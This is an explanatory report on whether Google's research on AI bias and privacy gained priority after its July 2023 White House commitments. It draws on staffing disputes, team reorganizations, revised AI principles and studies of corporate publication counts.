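There is no good public evidence that research on bias or privacy gained priority at Google after July 2023. The most relevant study found that leading AI companies, taken together, were paying less attention to bias. Google's work on privacy is easier to see, but it began long before the pledge. Google does not appear to have published the budget and staff figures that would show whether either area became a priority.

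Google's count of more than 300 papers doesn't show whether this research became a priority, because the count comes without a total for all papers, a yearly trend or a starting point near July 2023. At a hypothetical company, 300 papers on responsible AI would be 10% of 3,000 papers but 5% of 6,000. Even the share of papers is a rough guide to spending, because one training run for a large model can cost more than years of work on fairness.

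### Google's ethics teams before the pledge

Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell jointly led Google's AI ethics team until Gebru lost her job in 2020. Kahn (2022) reports in *Google launches $25 million A.I. sustainability effort with UN* that the conflict began when Google refused to let her team publish a paper on the risks of large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Google dismissed Mitchell months later. The company disputes that it removed the two women over the paper. Thousands of employees protested against Gebru's firing, and chief executive Sundar Pichai apologized for how Google had handled it.

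Google then brought its responsible-AI teams together (Grant and Bass, 2021, *Google's A.I. ethics team saga takes another turn*). Marian Croak, a vice president of engineering, took charge of them. In May 2021 she announced that Google would double its AI ethics research staff to 200 and increase their funding. That promise was much easier to check than the research pledge because it included a number.

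Tech Brew's *One year after promising to double AI ethics team* (2022) reports that Google would not give a timeline or any figures for staff or funding. Alex Hanna, who had left the ethics team that February, said the doubling "definitely hasn't happened". Croak said Google was still growing its responsible-AI teams and increasing its overall investment. Hanna was hardly neutral, since she had joined the research institute that Gebru founded, but Google had the staff numbers and chose not to use them to dispute her claim.

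Former and current staff also told Tech Brew about problems that more hiring would not have solved. Hanna said the process for approving papers was arbitrary and the outcome depended on who reviewed them. Google declined to say whether it had changed the process. Blake Lemoine, then an engineer in the responsible-AI division, said product groups such as Search and YouTube did not have to submit their work to the division for ethics review. He still thought Google was "heading in the right direction". Tulsee Doshi, the division's head of product, said that putting five or six separate teams under one leadership had made their work more visible within the company.

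Findings about bias sometimes affected products in this period. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) explained why the company had not released Imagen, its image generator. In early tests, Imagen tended to depict people with lighter skin and to follow Western gender stereotypes when it portrayed different professions. Bias was only one of several reasons, but a company gives up more by holding back a product than by publishing a paper, so the decision is better evidence that bias was a priority.

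By the spring of 2023, Google was under pressure to catch up with OpenAI's ChatGPT. In April it announced that it was merging DeepMind with Google Brain, another of its AI research groups, while research on privacy and responsible AI would stay in a separate division, Google Research. Fortune (2023) reported that workers had told Bloomberg the company was compromising on misinformation and other harms to catch up. When Google signed the pledge in July, it had an established research program but also strong commercial reasons to put other work first.

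### Google's research before 2023

Google was one of the stronger companies in this field when it signed. Ahmed, Das and colleagues (2024), in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research*, analyzed peer-reviewed papers published between 2010 and 2022, including nearly 680,000 from companies with AI patents and about 5.3 million from 100 leading US universities. They trained software to separate papers on responsible AI, meaning AI's ethical and social implications, from other AI research. They repeated the comparison with a keyword search and with a language model, and got similar results.

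Of the 519 companies that had published any AI research, only about a third had published anything on responsible AI. Leading companies also devoted a smaller share of their research to the subject than leading universities did. Google, IBM and Microsoft were exceptions, with rates comparable to those of elite universities. Google researchers contributed to ten of the 50 most-cited papers from three responsible-AI conferences, more than researchers from any other company.

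A company that only matched the universities would still be far from making responsible AI its top priority. In their main comparison, Ahmed and colleagues used a reference line of one responsible-AI paper for every 40 papers on conventional AI, so a company on that line would be publishing almost entirely on other subjects.

The researchers also compared the topics that companies and universities wrote about, though they treated companies as a group rather than looking at Google alone. Both wrote about privacy, but companies wrote relatively more about technical subjects, such as explaining a model's decisions, and less about human rights and the wider effects of AI on society. Few of the company papers seem to have contributed to inventions. Patents cited 88 responsible-AI papers by company researchers, compared with 7,532 on conventional AI. Google was among the three companies whose patents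 cited such work most often. But a team that fixes a biased product has little reason to patent the fix, so patents probably miss much of the practical use of this research.

The data end before the pledge, so they can only serve as a baseline. They make it likely that Google was already interested in the subject before the White House became involved.

### Research output after the pledge

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) covers January 2020 to March 2025, including about 20 months after Google signed the pledge. The researchers collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six US universities. Using keywords and an OpenAI model, they identified 1,178 papers on safety and reliability and placed each in one of eight categories, including "ethics and bias" and "privacy and security". When a paper had authors from several institutions,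 they divided the credit proportionally among those institutions.

They found that company research increasingly focused on testing models and on alignment, which means making models behave as people intend, while attention to bias had declined. In one passage they write that research on ethics and bias "now only receives attention from academic researchers". That is too strong, since Google published its study of bias in medical answers in 2024. Their more careful finding is that such research makes up a much larger share of the universities' citations than of the companies'.

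Companies devoted about 16% of their generative-AI papers to safety and reliability, compared with 12% for the universities. This fits the critics' worry that companies have favored other kinds of safety research over work on discrimination, although it does not prove that one replaced the other.

The trend is for five companies together. Strauss and colleagues combine Google and DeepMind, and credit them with 969 of the companies' 1,527 generative-AI papers after adjusting for shared authorship. That is 63% of the total, so a marked fall in company research on bias would probably include Google. It is still possible that Google's work held steady while the other four companies cut theirs. (Dividing Google's own figure of 300 papers by the 969 would not give a meaningful share, because the two counts cover different years and different kinds of AI.)

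The method may also exaggerate the decline. Each paper could go into only one category, and a study that tests a chatbot for racial bias fits both "ethics and bias" and "testing and evaluation". If researchers moved from writing about bias in general to testing particular models for it, the "ethics and bias" category would shrink even if they did as much work on bias as before. The sample also leaves out research on non-generative systems, such as those that recognize faces or rank job advertisements, though the research pledge covers it too.

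Google's record looks better on privacy. Strauss and colleagues note that its work on privacy and security stands out when they count papers rather than citations. They think the reason is commercial, since Google needs secure cloud services to sell its products. If so, the research would probably have continued without a pledge. Their privacy and security category also includes attacks on AI systems and the theft of model weights, so a high count could reflect work on protecting Google's models as much as people's personal data.

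### Moving the teams

Google reorganized its responsible-AI staff at least twice in the nine months after it signed the pledge. The first reorganization, in January 2024, affected the Responsible Innovation team, which checked whether internal projects followed Google's AI principles. Google had expanded the team in 2022. In the reorganization, Google moved 90% of the team into trust and safety, and the team's founder and leader, Jen Gennai, left suddenly, according to Digital Watch's *Google restructures its responsible AI innovation team*.

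Some employees wondered whether Google could still meet its goal of developing AI responsibly, which Pichai had just put at the top of the company's priorities for 2024. A spokesperson said the team's work would continue in a stronger form but declined to give details, according to OODA Loop's *Google Splits Up a Key AI Ethics Watchdog*, which summarizes the original WIRED report.

The team reviewed products, so the move did not mainly affect research. It was also not clearly a cut, since most of the team's members kept working in a related field. Google could argue that the move helped it keep the research pledge, which includes a promise to empower trust and safety teams. That argument depends largely on whether the reviewers kept the authority to challenge projects, which Google has not said.

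In the second reorganization, in April 2024, Pichai moved the responsible-AI teams from Google Research into Google DeepMind. He wanted them "to be closer to where the models are built and scaled", according to the memo quoted in Silicon UK's *Google Consolidates DeepMind And AI Research Teams*. MediaPost reported that Google also planned to invest more in testing AI systems through its central trust and safety team.

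Pichai's explanation addresses a staff complaint from two years earlier, when Lemoine said that people in the division had to work hard to get product teams to listen to them. Researchers who work beside the people building Gemini may find it easier to get a problem fixed before launch, but they may also find it harder to spend two years on a question unrelated to the next model, or to publish a result that reflects badly on it. Staff numbers and research budgets from before and after the move would help show which effect was larger, but Google has not made them public.

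In 2026, Google announced in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* that Demis Hassabis would become chair of Google DeepMind and devote his full attention to shaping artificial general intelligence. There is no sign so far that this has affected research on bias or privacy.

### New principles and fewer papers

In 2022, Google's AI principles listed seven objectives. The second was to avoid creating or reinforcing unfair bias, and the fifth was to build privacy into the design of AI. In February 2025, Google described a new version centered on "bold innovation, responsible development, and collaborative partnership". Neither bias nor privacy is among these three themes.

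Google said it had adopted the new principles because AI had become a general-purpose technology used by billions of people, and that the principles reflected what it was learning as AI advanced. In the same report, it said it still aimed to minimize unfair bias, and it listed privacy among the requirements that models must meet.

The principles guide what Google builds, so rewriting them did not cut funding for any research project. But they could still matter to researchers who need to justify their work inside the company. When members of the Google Translate team built a dataset for studying gender bias, Google presented the work as following the second principle. A researcher proposing a similar project today would have a less specific principle to cite.

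Strauss and colleagues also found that several institutions published fewer papers on generative AI in 2024 than in 2023, with a particularly steep drop at Google DeepMind. They cite an April 2025 Financial Times report that the laboratory was slowing its research releases to keep a competitive edge. They also suggest that it was becoming less of a pure research laboratory, since it now houses the Gemini product. Some of the decline may have causes outside Google, because Microsoft and three of the universities also published noticeably fewer papers.

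None of this shows that Google held back papers on bias. Two months before the newspaper's report, Google said it remained committed to sharing what it learned. But the responsible-AI researchers now work in the part of the company where publication fell most, so outsiders may see fewer of their papers even if the researchers are doing as much research as before.

### Whether the pledge made a difference

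Rishi Bommasani, who advised on MIT Technology Review's 2024 assessment, said at the time it was unclear whether the companies would have taken the same steps without the commitments. Evidence since then gives little reason to think the research pledge changed much at Google.

All five companies in the sample of Strauss and colleagues signed the commitments in July 2023, while the universities did not. The study suggests that the companies' attention to bias fell and held up less well than the universities' did, the opposite of what we would expect if the pledge had led companies to do more research on the subject. The comparison is crude, because the rush to compete with ChatGPT affected companies far more than universities, and the decline might have been steeper without the pledge. Still, a large positive effect would be hard to reconcile with these results.

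Google's own projects look much the same before and after the July 2023 pledge. Before it, the Translate researchers built their dataset from Wikipedia biographies of people from 90 countries. They used it to show that a model that used surrounding sentences made 67% fewer gender errors than earlier models, and Google released the dataset for others to use. The 2024 study of medical answers is similar work on a newer type of model, and both it and the privacy model VaultGemma built on research from before the pledge.

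The Digital Futures Project is the best candidate for something new, but it launched only seven weeks after the signing, and a grant program of that size probably took longer to arrange. Google may have been planning it already, or may have prepared it while negotiating the commitments with the White House.

Pichai had the commitments in mind when he reorganized Google in April 2024. In *Building for our AI future*, the memo announcing the changes, he opened the section on responsibility and safety by recalling that Google and other companies had committed the year before to "a set of measures to develop AI safely and responsibly". This is the closest thing to a public link between the commitments and a decision about Google's responsible-AI researchers. But he said he was moving the researchers to bring them closer to the models, and Google might well have moved them without the commitments,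 since it was also merging its model-building teams.
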